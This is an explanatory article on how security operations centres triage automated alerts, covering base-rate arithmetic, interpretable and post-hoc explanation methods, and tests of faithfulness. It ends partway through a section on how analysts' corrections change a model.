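# Human analysts and interpretable models in security operations: questioning and correcting automated alerts

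## Alerts, analysts and models in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and decides which warnings need action. Some organisations run their own and others buy the service. A team typically has only two to ten people, who cannot review everything that happens on a network, so software checks the activity first and raises alerts, which are notices that something may be an attack. Analysts then triage the alerts, which means making a first decision on whether to close each one, investigate it or pass it on.

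Most alerts turn out not to matter. For about a decade, researchers and vendors have been building models to reduce the number that analysts have to review, at first by filtering and ranking alerts, and more recently with language-model agents that investigate before a person looks. These models make mistakes, and an analyst who suspects one needs a way to find out why the model produced its verdict and to make a correction that lasts beyond the current case.

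### One alert, from log entry to closed ticket

Every login, network connection and file download can leave a line in a log on a server, laptop or firewall. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security site, describes how a security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers those lines in one place and checks them against rules and a baseline of ordinary activity. Alerts can come from detection rules or learned detectors. A detection rule is a condition that someone has written, such as "one machine tried to reach more than 200 others within ten minutes". A learned detector is a model that uses patterns from past activity, rather than a written condition, to score new activity for how unusual it is or how closely it resembles earlier attacks.

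In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois, from the centre's alerts and incident report. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured Postgres database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to it, then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and guess passwords. The centre's network monitor raised 1,101 related alerts, of which 1,069 concerned a single burst of web login attempts. All but one of the 1,101 named the hijacked server, so it was mostly the activity after the break-in that exposed the attacker. The monitor raised another 16,738 unrelated alerts that day.

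Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket (the running record of a case), confirmed a malicious download and suspended related servers. On 23 December, six weeks later, they restored an image of the server for forensic work and shut it down. This pace was not unusual for the centre, which detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened but then took 53 days on average to investigate them.

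This SOC has nine members. Many centres divide the work into tiers, which Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, their review of the research, set out as follows: tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats. Tier 1 analysts are usually the most junior. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, sort the information they use into four kinds:

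- whether the alert is relevant to this network at all;
- what other alerts surround it;
- what the affected machine is and how it behaves;
- whether there is evidence of an attack, and of its success.

The surrounding alerts would have been informative about the Postgres server, since a database machine has little reason to start guessing other machines' passwords. But analysts differ in what they check and in what order, and much of what they know about their own network is not written down.

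Language-model agents now do part of the tier 1 job. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one that, by default, waits five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive. It checks the alert's details first and stops there if the risk is low. Otherwise it looks up addresses and file fingerprints in threat databases, searches the logs for related traffic, and rebuilds the chain of programs that led to the suspicious action. It uses the results to decide what to search for next. A run takes about a minute on average, and the analyst gets a verdict, a confidence level, a written summary and a timeline of the steps. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that, by Google's count, the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts. These figures for volume and speed don't show how many of the verdicts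 were right.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent also acts on its verdicts. It classifies alerts it judges harmless as false positives and closes them, and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. This is a resolve-benign protocol, in which the system closes what it judges benign and analysts are shown only the rest. Analysts can still look up the closed cases, which are tagged, but those cases are no longer in the queue. Elastic, another SIEM vendor, put its AlertZero agents into technical preview in November 2026. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) reports that they investigate alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence.

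### False positives and benign triggers

An alert can waste an analyst's time in two ways. It can be a false alarm, where a badly written rule or bad data makes harmless activity look like an attack. It can also be a benign trigger, where the rule correctly detects an activity that turns out to be legitimate, such as a port scan by the organisation's own vulnerability checker. The analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

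Both count as false positives, since neither is an attack, but they are separate problems to fix. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) point out in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that some researchers do not count benign triggers as false positives, so a false-positive figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

Yang and colleagues put numbers on this at the Illinois centre. They sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

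| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The table has no separate row for false alarms in the strict sense. They fall within the unknown quarter, along with unexplained benign triggers and possibly attacks that everyone missed. The benign-trigger share is a lower bound, because the researchers and two of the centre's analysts counted only clear cases. Over a third of that share consists of logging failures, which nobody would mistake for an intrusion. The figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, so the proportions may not hold for a bank.

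After a false alarm, the analyst should change the rule or the data so that the alert stops firing on that sort of activity. After a benign trigger, the rule should keep working. The system lacked a fact about the organisation, for instance that a certain address belongs to the in-house scanner. The correction should record that fact and as little else as possible, because an attacker who takes over the scanner will set off the same alert. Saban (2022), in *Reduce time to response with classification*, builds this distinction into the labels for Microsoft's Defender product. Analysts generally do not want to see a false positive again, but they should expect further alerts on "informational, expected activity" in case a real attacker causes the next one.

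Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, makes a similar distinction. Analysts must give a reason when they close an incident, and the menu separates "suspicious but expected" from two types of false positive, incorrect alert logic and incorrect data. Analysts can also create an exception that automatically closes matching incidents. Microsoft says these exceptions expire after 24 hours by default. The standard example is maintenance work, where activity that is harmless during the maintenance window would be a true incident outside it. An exception that requires both a particular address and a particular user is safer than one that accepts either.

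The distinction can still be lost when analysts give feedback to a model. Analysts who teach Microsoft's triage agent choose between two labels, phishing and not malicious. A company's own phishing exercise fits neither label well, so the analyst has to explain the difference in the text entered with the label. The relevant facts can also go unrecorded. When Yang and colleagues ranked the addresses that had attacked the Illinois centre most persistently, the top address, active for 573 days, belonged to a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented.

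### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even a good detector produces mostly false positives when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 events are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly fires on 1% of the other events will raise about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not an attack | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
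| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The analyst receives about 109 alerts, and 9 of them are real.

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks: 9 out of 109, or about 8%. The missed attack is a false negative. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

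The F1 score here is about 0.15. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so poor precision keeps it low even when recall is high. Accuracy can be high despite poor precision. This detector classifies about 99% of events correctly, but a detector that never fires would score 99.9%.

The phrase "false-positive rate" is confusing here. In the example, the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of all harmless events. But 92% of the alerts it puts in the queue are false, and an analyst may well call that the false-positive rate.

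Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to security using Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, precision is

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records involve an intrusion. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector misses nothing. Raising this share, the detector's precision, to two-thirds requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, so precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Axelsson also expected low precision to teach staff to ignore alarms, but the calculation cannot test that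 prediction.

In the Illinois data, the share of alerts that were real depends heavily on what counts as an attack. It was about one in 13,000 if only successful compromises count, and more than one in four if failed attempts count too. Recall is even harder to establish. Of the 11 successful attacks recorded between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert, and account owners or other parties found them. That gives a recall of seven out of 11, or 64%, but the total leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

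The same arithmetic explains the appeal of a second model that screens the detector's alerts. Attacks make up a much larger share of the alert queue than of the raw logs. Suppose a triage model keeps 90% of the 9 real alerts and wrongly keeps 10% of the 100 false ones. The analyst then has about 18 alerts, of which about 8 are real, so precision rises from 8% to 45%. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. Under a resolve-benign protocol, the alert for the extra missed attack is closed, and an analyst will find it only by reviewing closed tickets.

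### The loop, and what counts as a reason

An analyst who can question a model and correct it is part of a loop with four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict on an alert: malicious, benign or uncertain.
2. The system shows reasons for the verdict.
3. The analyst tests those reasons against the logs and against what they know of the organisation.
4. The analyst's correction returns to the system, which can reuse it.

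Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, compare this to an apprenticeship in which the agent proposes an answer and the analyst adds guidance or refutes the answer with reasons. They acknowledge that the comparison fails at the fourth step. A human apprentice learns from being corrected, but a language-model agent needs a specific mechanism to store what the analyst said and use it later.

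In Microsoft's triage agent, an analyst's correction goes through several stages before it can affect later verdicts. An analyst who disagrees with the agent changes the classification and types a reason, which by default is only stored in an audit record. The analyst can choose to use the reason to teach the agent, and can then preview the "lesson" that the software has drawn from it. The software also checks the lesson for conflicts with earlier feedback. The lesson enters the agent's memory only after the analyst saves it, and then serves as evidence on similar alerts. This teaching process is available only for email and collaboration alerts. The agent also triages cloud and identity alerts, but for these analysts can only change the verdict.

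What an analyst can test in the third step depends on the kind of explanation available. An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules, or a score that adds three points for a login from a new country and two for an unfamiliar device. If the verdict is wrong, the analyst can identify the rule or score item responsible. A person can't read a detector built from several hundred decision trees this way, so a separate method explains its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. A common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score. Post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the model actually used.

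Agents that display their evidence are a third case. The analyst can see which searches the agent ran and which log lines they returned, and can rerun the searches. This makes it easy to overturn a verdict that rests on a misread log line. But the step from evidence to verdict takes place inside a large neural network, and the written rationale is more output from that network. Microsoft's documentation describes the agent's activity view as showing "the logic behind the agent's final classification", but a list of steps does not establish how the agent got from the evidence to its verdict.

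Analysts are not fully transparent either. At one European SOC, Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts gave the right verdict in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations matched the real cause. A system that learns from analysts' stated reasons could easily learn a wrong reason for a correct verdict.

### Reliance, trust and performance

Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence against it. An analyst shows it by closing an alert because the agent's verdict was "benign" when a log line on the same screen shows a malicious download. The absence of an alert can mislead analysts in a similar way. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that teams may come to rely on the platform's alerting, which makes attacks that raise no alert more dangerous. The resolve-benign protocol is different because the analyst never sees the evidence and so cannot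 disregard it. Even a good explanation cannot help in that case, because nobody opens the ticket.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, each either malicious or benign, and 90 are correct. One analyst accepts them all and is right 90 times. Another catches all ten errors but overturns ten correct verdicts, and is also right 90 times. Both are exactly as accurate as the model alone, although the first relies on it too much and the second too little.

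Analysts' trust in a system is an attitude, so it can change when performance does not. A fluent explanation may make analysts more confident in a model that is no more accurate than before. A filter that removes false alarms may also improve analysts' decisions even if they never form an opinion of it. Trust is justified to the extent that it matches the model's reliability on the kind of alert being handled, so assessing this requires measuring both trust and reliability.

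No single kind of study measures everything. Computer tests can measure detection errors and the faithfulness of explanations without involving analysts. Simulations can show how corrections would change a model, given assumptions about how analysts behave. Interviews and surveys record what analysts think of their tools, which may differ from how they use them. Small experiments can measure analysts' judgements on prepared alerts, and randomised trials can show whether a tool caused a difference. Studies of working security operations centres record real queues and workloads, but usually have no comparison group. Breach reports can show how a correct alert failed to prevent a breach, but they cover only successful attacks, so they cannot show how often this happens. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues graded, only a small subset came from production or field settings. Their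 survey found comparatively little evidence that the many sophisticated systems in the literature stay effective in a real security operations centre.

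## How a model's reasons are shown, and computer tests of their faithfulness

Suppose an employee's account fails to log in forty times in ten minutes. The attempts come from a country that is new for the account, on a laptop the company already knows. A small model scores the alert by adding up points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| Forty failed logins | +2.0 |
| New country | +1.5 |
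| Known device | −1.0 |
| Total | −0.5 |

The points are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of an attack and the chance of no attack. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts a total z into a probability, here about 0.38.

The analyst looks up the address and recognises it as the exit of the company's own VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use for remote work. The "new country" is where the VPN's traffic exits. Without the "new country" term, the total is −2.0 and the probability is about 0.12. The analyst now knows which reason was wrong and how much it contributed. Listing the exit address as the company's own would correct this without changing the points for failed logins.

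Few explanations are better than this one, but the table doesn't show where the 1.5 came from or which database matched the address to a country. The model also assumes that a new country adds the same amount whatever else happened. If a new country matters only when one of the logins succeeds, the model is wrong even though it is easy to read.

### Dividing up the credit: SHAP and LIME

For detectors that nobody can read this way, the best-known feature attribution method is SHAP. It applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the facts about the alert. For each fact i, SHAP takes every group S of the other facts, measures how much the model's output v changes when i joins the group, and averages the changes:

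φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts and |S| is the size of the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that every order in which the facts could be added counts equally. The resulting values, called Shapley values, add up to the difference between the output for this alert and the output with no facts.

If a missing fact is worth zero points, the Shapley values in log-odds are the points in the table. Calculating them in probabilities takes more steps. The new country raises the probability by 0.13 on its own, by 0.35 with only the forty failures present, by 0.06 with only the known device, and by 0.26 with both. Weighting these increases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding them gives a Shapley value of 0.20. The Shapley value is 0.26 for the forty failures and −0.13 for the known device. The three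 values add up to 0.33, the rise from 0.05 with no facts to 0.38 with all three.

So the new country gets a credit of 0.20, but removing it lowers the probability by 0.26. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. The SHAP value measures how much the fact contributed, while this analyst wants to know what happens if the fact is wrong, and subtracting 0.20 from 0.38 would give the wrong answer. The chart also doesn't show the reference point. SHAP software usually fills in "missing" facts from past data, so the same alert can get different values when the past data change. The software also often has to approximate the values, because 40 inputs form about a trillion possible groups.

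LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is for a slightly different question: which facts matter for alerts that look almost like this one? It makes many altered copies of the alert, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f, π sets how much weight nearby copies get, and Ω penalises complexity. A lot depends on π. If LIME counts all eight combinations of the three login facts equally, the new country gets a weight of 0.20. If it uses only the original and the copies that drop a single fact, the weight is 0.26. An analyst looking at the bar chart can't tell which of these happened.

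### Counterfactuals, thresholds and calibrated confidence

A counterfactual explanation gives the probability the model would have produced if an input had been different, without dividing credit among the inputs. An example is "had the country been familiar, the probability would have been 0.12." This answers the analyst's original question. But the verdict might not have changed, because 0.12 may still be above the threshold for escalating an alert.

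The threshold ought to follow from the costs of the two kinds of error, as Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, set out. Let p be the probability of an attack. Closing the alert costs p × C(missed attack) on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Escalating is the cheaper choice once p reaches

t* = C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed attack)]

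If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the failed-login alert still deserves investigation after the analyst has struck out the new country. If it does only five times as much harm, t* is about 0.17, and the analyst can close the alert after the same correction.

This affects which counterfactuals are worth showing. At ten to one, the forty failures are the only single fact whose removal would close the alert, by lowering the probability to 0.08. That counterfactual is true of the model but of little use to the analyst, because the failures did happen. Complex models have many possible counterfactuals, and the analyst sees only the one the software selects.

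The threshold formula also assumes that the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A model is calibrated if, among all the alerts it scores at about 0.38, about 38% are attacks. Raw scores often fail this test. The usual repair is to compare scores with known outcomes and fit a curve that converts one into the other. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two models on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic. One was a logistic regression, which adds up points like the login model, and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They counted a missed attack as ten times as costly as a false alarm:

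| Model and escalation rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw score of 0.5 or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated score of 0.09 or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, raw score of 0.5 or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, calibrated score of 0.09 or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

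These savings are large, but the lower threshold may well account for most of them. The second rule for each model changes both the calibration and the threshold, and the comparison includes no raw scores with a threshold of 0.09, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, even if it falls below the threshold. This rule has no effect when the threshold is 0.09, because all such alerts are already above it.

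Chowdhury and Tanvir also simulated analysts who see raw scores and escalate only at 0.7 or above. These analysts missed 32,490 attacks when using the logistic regression's scores. No real analysts took part, and the 0.7 threshold is an assumption about how people behave. Attacks are much more common in the benchmark than in an ordinary company's traffic, so a centre would have to refit the calibration curve on its own alerts.

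Calibrated confidence helps an analyst decide whether an alert is worth investigating, but it doesn't show why the model gave an alert its score. For example, traffic from a VPN exit and traffic from a botnet can both score 0.38.

### Attention over sequences of alerts

*DEEPCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that assesses an alert in context, as analysts do, using up to ten earlier events from the same machine within a day. A neural network learns to predict each event from the ones before it, giving each earlier event an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system then groups alerts whose weighted histories are similar. An analyst labels a group after checking about ten examples, and the system applies that label to later alerts that match.

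DeepCASE was tested on 10.5 million events that 20 organisations had recorded over five months. Using labels from the first month, it classified 87% of the later events automatically and assigned the correct risk level, out of five, to 91% of those. Nearly all the errors overstated the risk, and only 47 understated it. One of the 47 events with understated risk was the first sign of the Bladabindi backdoor. No events preceded it, so there was nothing for the attention weights to highlight.

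Attention weights let an analyst check which earlier events tie an alert to others like it. DeepCASE includes a step called an attention query, which freezes the part of the network that makes the prediction and adjusts the weights until the event that really happened becomes as likely as possible. This raised the share of events with a confident enough prediction from 86% to 92%. The analyst therefore sees the weights that would have led to the right prediction, which may differ from the ones the network first produced, so they can't be read as a record of what the network used. They are reasonable for sorting alerts into groups, but as an explanation they are closer to a justification after the fact. They also leave out anything older than a day or more than ten events back, so the important event can be missed if an attacker waits or a noisy rule triggers many events.

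Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, were the first to check these explanations against expert judgement. They took 24.5 million alerts from an educational institution and replayed the traffic of ten successful attacks into the same environment. An expert from the SOC that monitors the institution then rated how relevant each earlier event was to the attack alerts. The researchers compared these ratings with DeepCASE's weights on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions). About half of the explanations scored 0.75 or more, but on unfiltered alerts about 30% scored 0.25 or less. Agreement improved after they removed alerts generated by noisy detection rules.

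A second expert agreed with the first only about as well as DeepCASE did, so the result does not show that 30% of the explanations were false. The experts had most trouble with alerts for which no earlier event was relevant, because the model must still assign its weights to some of those events. Agreement with experts also differs from faithfulness. If a model relied on irrelevant evidence, experts would give a low score to an explanation that accurately showed this.

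### Highlighted edges in graphs of system activity

Some detectors work on a provenance graph, a map of what happened inside a computer. Its nodes are programs, files and network addresses, and its edges are events, such as one program starting another. One of these detectors, KAIROS, predicts the type of each event from its surroundings and treats events it predicts badly as suspicious. When it raises an alert, the analyst gets a piece of the graph, with little indication of which part caused the alert.

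*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds three existing explanation methods to KAIROS. For the most surprising events in each 15-minute window, it searches for a small set of edges that is enough to preserve the model's score, then ranks them by importance. In a test on a recorded attack from a public dataset made for DARPA, the US defence research agency, the top edge was a web server program starting a command shell. The next two were the shell's access to a file in a temporary folder and its connection to an outside address.

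An analyst can use this to ask which link in the chain set off the alert, which is far easier than reading thousands of events. But the picture doesn't show that other sets of edges might have done just as well. Logs often record the same act in several ways, and Dhanuka and Rastogi found that small changes in the starting values could lead the software to select different edges. One of their three methods addresses this by averaging over many possible selections. It also calculates an uncertainty value for each edge, but the software leaves that value out of the final report.

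### Written rationales from language models

A language-model agent might explain the login alert by writing, "Forty failures from an unfamiliar country are consistent with password guessing." This kind of reason is the easiest to read and dispute, because the analyst can reply that the address belongs to the VPN. It also shows the least about how the agent reached its verdict, since the agent might have called the alert malicious whatever the country. Shapley values must add up to the model's output, but a written explanation has no such constraint.

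A tester can check this by changing the country in a copy of the alert, running the agent again several times, and seeing whether the verdict changes as the rationale implies. Common measures of quality would not reveal an unfaithful rationale. For language-model tools, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how often the model makes things up, how much investigation time it saves, how well it resists text that attackers plant to steer it, and how heavy the analyst's mental workload is. An agent could do well on all four even if its rationale cited accurate facts from the logs that did not influence its verdict.

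### Deletion tests

Most computer tests of faithfulness rest on one idea: delete the inputs that the explanation picks out and see whether the model's output changes. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = original score − score without the highlighted inputs

sufficiency = original score − score with only the highlighted inputs

An explanation scores well when its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low, despite what the name "sufficiency" suggests. Suppose the explanation for the login alert is just "forty failures". Deleting this evidence lowers the probability from 0.38 to 0.08, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. Keeping only this evidence lowers the probability from 0.38 to 0.27, so sufficiency is 0.11.

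For PROVEX, Dhanuka and Rastogi report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. Readers of the paper need some care here, because another passage defines sufficiency the opposite way, so that high values are good. They also removed individual edges and ran the detector again:

| Edge removed | Change in anomaly score | Alert still raised? |
|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | −78% | No |
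| Shell to file in temporary folder | −52% | No |
| Shell connects to outside address | −41% | No |
| Login service to log file (ranked low) | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduled task to temporary folder (ranked low) | −1% | Yes |

This is good evidence that the highlighted edges drove this alert. It also amounts to a set of counterfactuals, although Dhanuka and Rastogi list counterfactual explanations among the things they did not produce. But it covers only one attack on one machine, and they did not compare their methods with a random choice of edges or measure how much the explanations vary from run to run.

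Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, ran a larger test on 60 days of alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology, which people had labelled important or irrelevant. They took a balanced sample of 20,000 alert groups, trained a neural network on four fifths of it and tested the network on the rest. It classified 3,985 of the 4,000 test cases correctly. They then compared four attribution methods, SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on 2,000 cases. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input feature along a path from the reference to the actual alert.

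Their main measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the credit an explanation gives to random sets of inputs and the drop in the model's output when the software replaces each set with neutral values. A perfect explanation scores 1, as the points in the login table would if the output were in log-odds. They also measured how much an explanation changes between near-identical alerts, and how closely the top inputs match five that the centre's analysts had named as important.

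| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Change between similar alerts (lower is better) | Match with analysts' five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT was clearly the best method on this network, but it needs access to the network's internals, which a vendor may not allow. The 0.4 for SHAP and LIME is worrying because these are the two methods analysts are most likely to have heard of, and at that level their bar charts are only a loose guide to what the network used.

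The match with the analysts' inputs is harder to interpret. One of the five inputs is the output of an older clustering system that judges whether the alert is an outlier. Telling an analyst that the network relied on this input doesn't explain how the older system reached its result. The list is also the same for every alert, although the VPN exit matters for only some of them. Kalakoti and colleagues also report the share of total credit that goes to the five inputs. For DeepLIFT, this share averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25. It probably varies this much because positive and negative credits cancel out in the total, so the average means very little.

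A weakness of deletion tests is that removing an input can create an alert that could never occur, such as a shell that opens files without any program having started it. The training data contained nothing like that, so the model's response may have little to do with how it handles real alerts. The result also depends on which neutral value replaces the removed input, and the test favors methods that measure credit from the same neutral values.

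### Decision trees that exposed shortcuts

Explaining alerts one at a time can miss a fault that affects all of them. Another approach is to build a simple copy of the whole model. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a decision tree to imitate an opaque model, generating extra examples so that the tree would not just memorise the training data. They tried it on a model of diabetes risk, among others, and a physician confirmed a causal problem that the explanations had revealed.

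Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to network models in *AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes*. Their tool, Trustee, takes a trained model and its training data and produces a report and a small tree that agrees with the model as closely as possible. They ran it on published models that they could fully reproduce. The trees gave evidence of problems that high test scores had not revealed: shortcuts (features that predict the right answer in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task), other spurious correlations, and likely failure on unfamiliar data.

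Later work used the trees to fix the data. In *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), researchers extracted trees from four models and found that the top branches were identical. The models relied on a packet's "time to live", a counter that drops by one at each router. In a laboratory dataset, that number can reveal which machine was the attacker. The researchers collected new data, and the next trees revealed a second shortcut, in a field that records how much data one side is ready to receive. After another round, the trees showed no further shortcuts, though the researchers do not guarantee that no other bias remains. LIME and SHAP had also pointed to the time-to-live counter, but their results alone were not enough to show whether the models were using it as a shortcut.

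The problem persists. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) examines models that classify encrypted traffic using headers, timing and similar clues, because the content is unreadable. Timestamps in the headers can identify a mobile app well in one dataset but fail where devices randomise or disable them. Explanation tools for such models are improving. In *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025) describe a tool that masks parts of the traffic to find the most influential bytes, and they report results about 42% better than existing methods. Somebody who understands the network still has to decide whether those bytes are a good reason for the classification or an accident of the data.

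An analyst can use an extracted decision tree to see what the model generally relies on. However, the tree only approximates the model, and its agreement with the model is averaged over all alerts. Because attacks are rare, a tree could match the model on 99% of alerts yet differ on most of the attacks.

### Readable models or explained ones

The case for models that are readable by design is that their explanations can't be unfaithful. The points in the login table are the calculation itself, so they don't need a deletion test, and the analyst can correct one term and know exactly what will change.

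Readable rules can also be very accurate where they apply. Van Ede and colleagues ran two open-source collections of expert-written rules on the same data as DeepCASE. The rules gave the right risk level for over 99% of the events they covered, compared with 91% for DeepCASE. But the two collections covered only 37% and 25% of events, while DeepCASE classified 87% automatically. The rules were written for known attack patterns, which are probably easier cases, so the accuracy figures are not directly comparable. In this dataset the readable rules fell short mainly in coverage, and van Ede and colleagues suggest using both kinds of system together.

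The best argument for opaque models is that they can catch more attacks. In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, with calibrated scores and the cost-based threshold, the random forest missed 77 attacks, compared with 2,286 for the logistic regression, and raised fewer false alarms. If a gap like that occurred in a real centre, no explanation could make up for it. But with raw scores and a threshold of 0.5, the logistic regression had the lower total cost. Most analysts could not read a logistic regression over dozens of network statistics anyway.

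Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that centres may not have to trade detection performance for explainability. Their study doesn't settle this, because they do not report how a short rule list or an additive model would have done on the same alerts. Such a model might have done nearly as well, because one of the inputs was already another system's outlier verdict. Ndichu and colleagues recommend simple baselines like logistic regression for this reason. Even a measure as simple as switching off noisy rules removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts in Teuwen and colleagues' data, although this can also leave some attacks undetected.

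A sensible policy is to start with the readable model and replace it only if an opaque one does clearly better on the centre's own recent alerts. If it does, the centre should test the explanations on that model, since the best method in Tallinn was nearly twice as faithful as SHAP.

### Faithful explanations that may not help

None of these tests measures whether an analyst makes a better decision. In the PROVEX study, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance activity in one window after the attack, and the software correctly highlighted the unusual edges. One analyst might recognise the maintenance job from those edges and close the alert, while another might take the highlighting as further evidence of an intrusion, but the deletion test gives the same score in both cases.

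Researchers seldom find out which of these happens. Only 14% of the papers that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed in *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, included a user study. Dhanuka and Rastogi got limited feedback from peers but did no formal study with analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an experiment with 40 participants but left running it for future work.

The failed-login alert shows why such studies matter. The "+1.5 for a new country" was fully faithful to the model, and it helped because the analyst happened to know the VPN exit's address. A new analyst who didn't know the address might have read the same line as another reason to lock the employee's account.

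## How analysts' corrections change a model, and simulations of the result

An analyst who knows the VPN exit's address can close the failed-login alert in a minute. Keeping the system from repeating the mistake is harder, and the form of the correction affects which later attacks the system will catch. The analyst's verdict can serve as a label the next time the model is trained. The analyst can also write a suppression rule, which hides every later alert that meets a condition. They can correct a fact the score relied on, dispute the model's reason, or give a language-model agent a new instruction. The centre can also change the rule for when the system sends an alert to a person.

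### Three corrections to one alert

Suppose a month later an attacker with a stolen VPN password connects from their own laptop and makes forty failed login attempts on another employee's account. The attempts come from the VPN exit, but the device is unfamiliar, so the model doesn't subtract a point for a known device. Without correction, the total is −3.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62.

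Marking the original alert benign has no effect on this until the system trains on the label. In an additive model, a common training step moves every value that counted towards the alert:

new value = old value − step size × (p − y)

Here p is the model's probability, and y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign alert. With a step size of 1, the starting value and the three items each fall by 0.38.

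The table compares this with suppressing every alert from the VPN exit and with correcting only the country feature by listing the exit address as the company's own. The last column shows forty failed logins from a known laptop in its usual country. These are unrelated to the VPN and could mean that malware on the laptop is guessing passwords.

| Correction | Same harmless alert again | Later attack through the VPN | Failures from a known laptop, usual country |
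|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| One alert marked benign | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| All alerts from the exit suppressed | No alert | No alert | 0.12 |
| Country feature corrected | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

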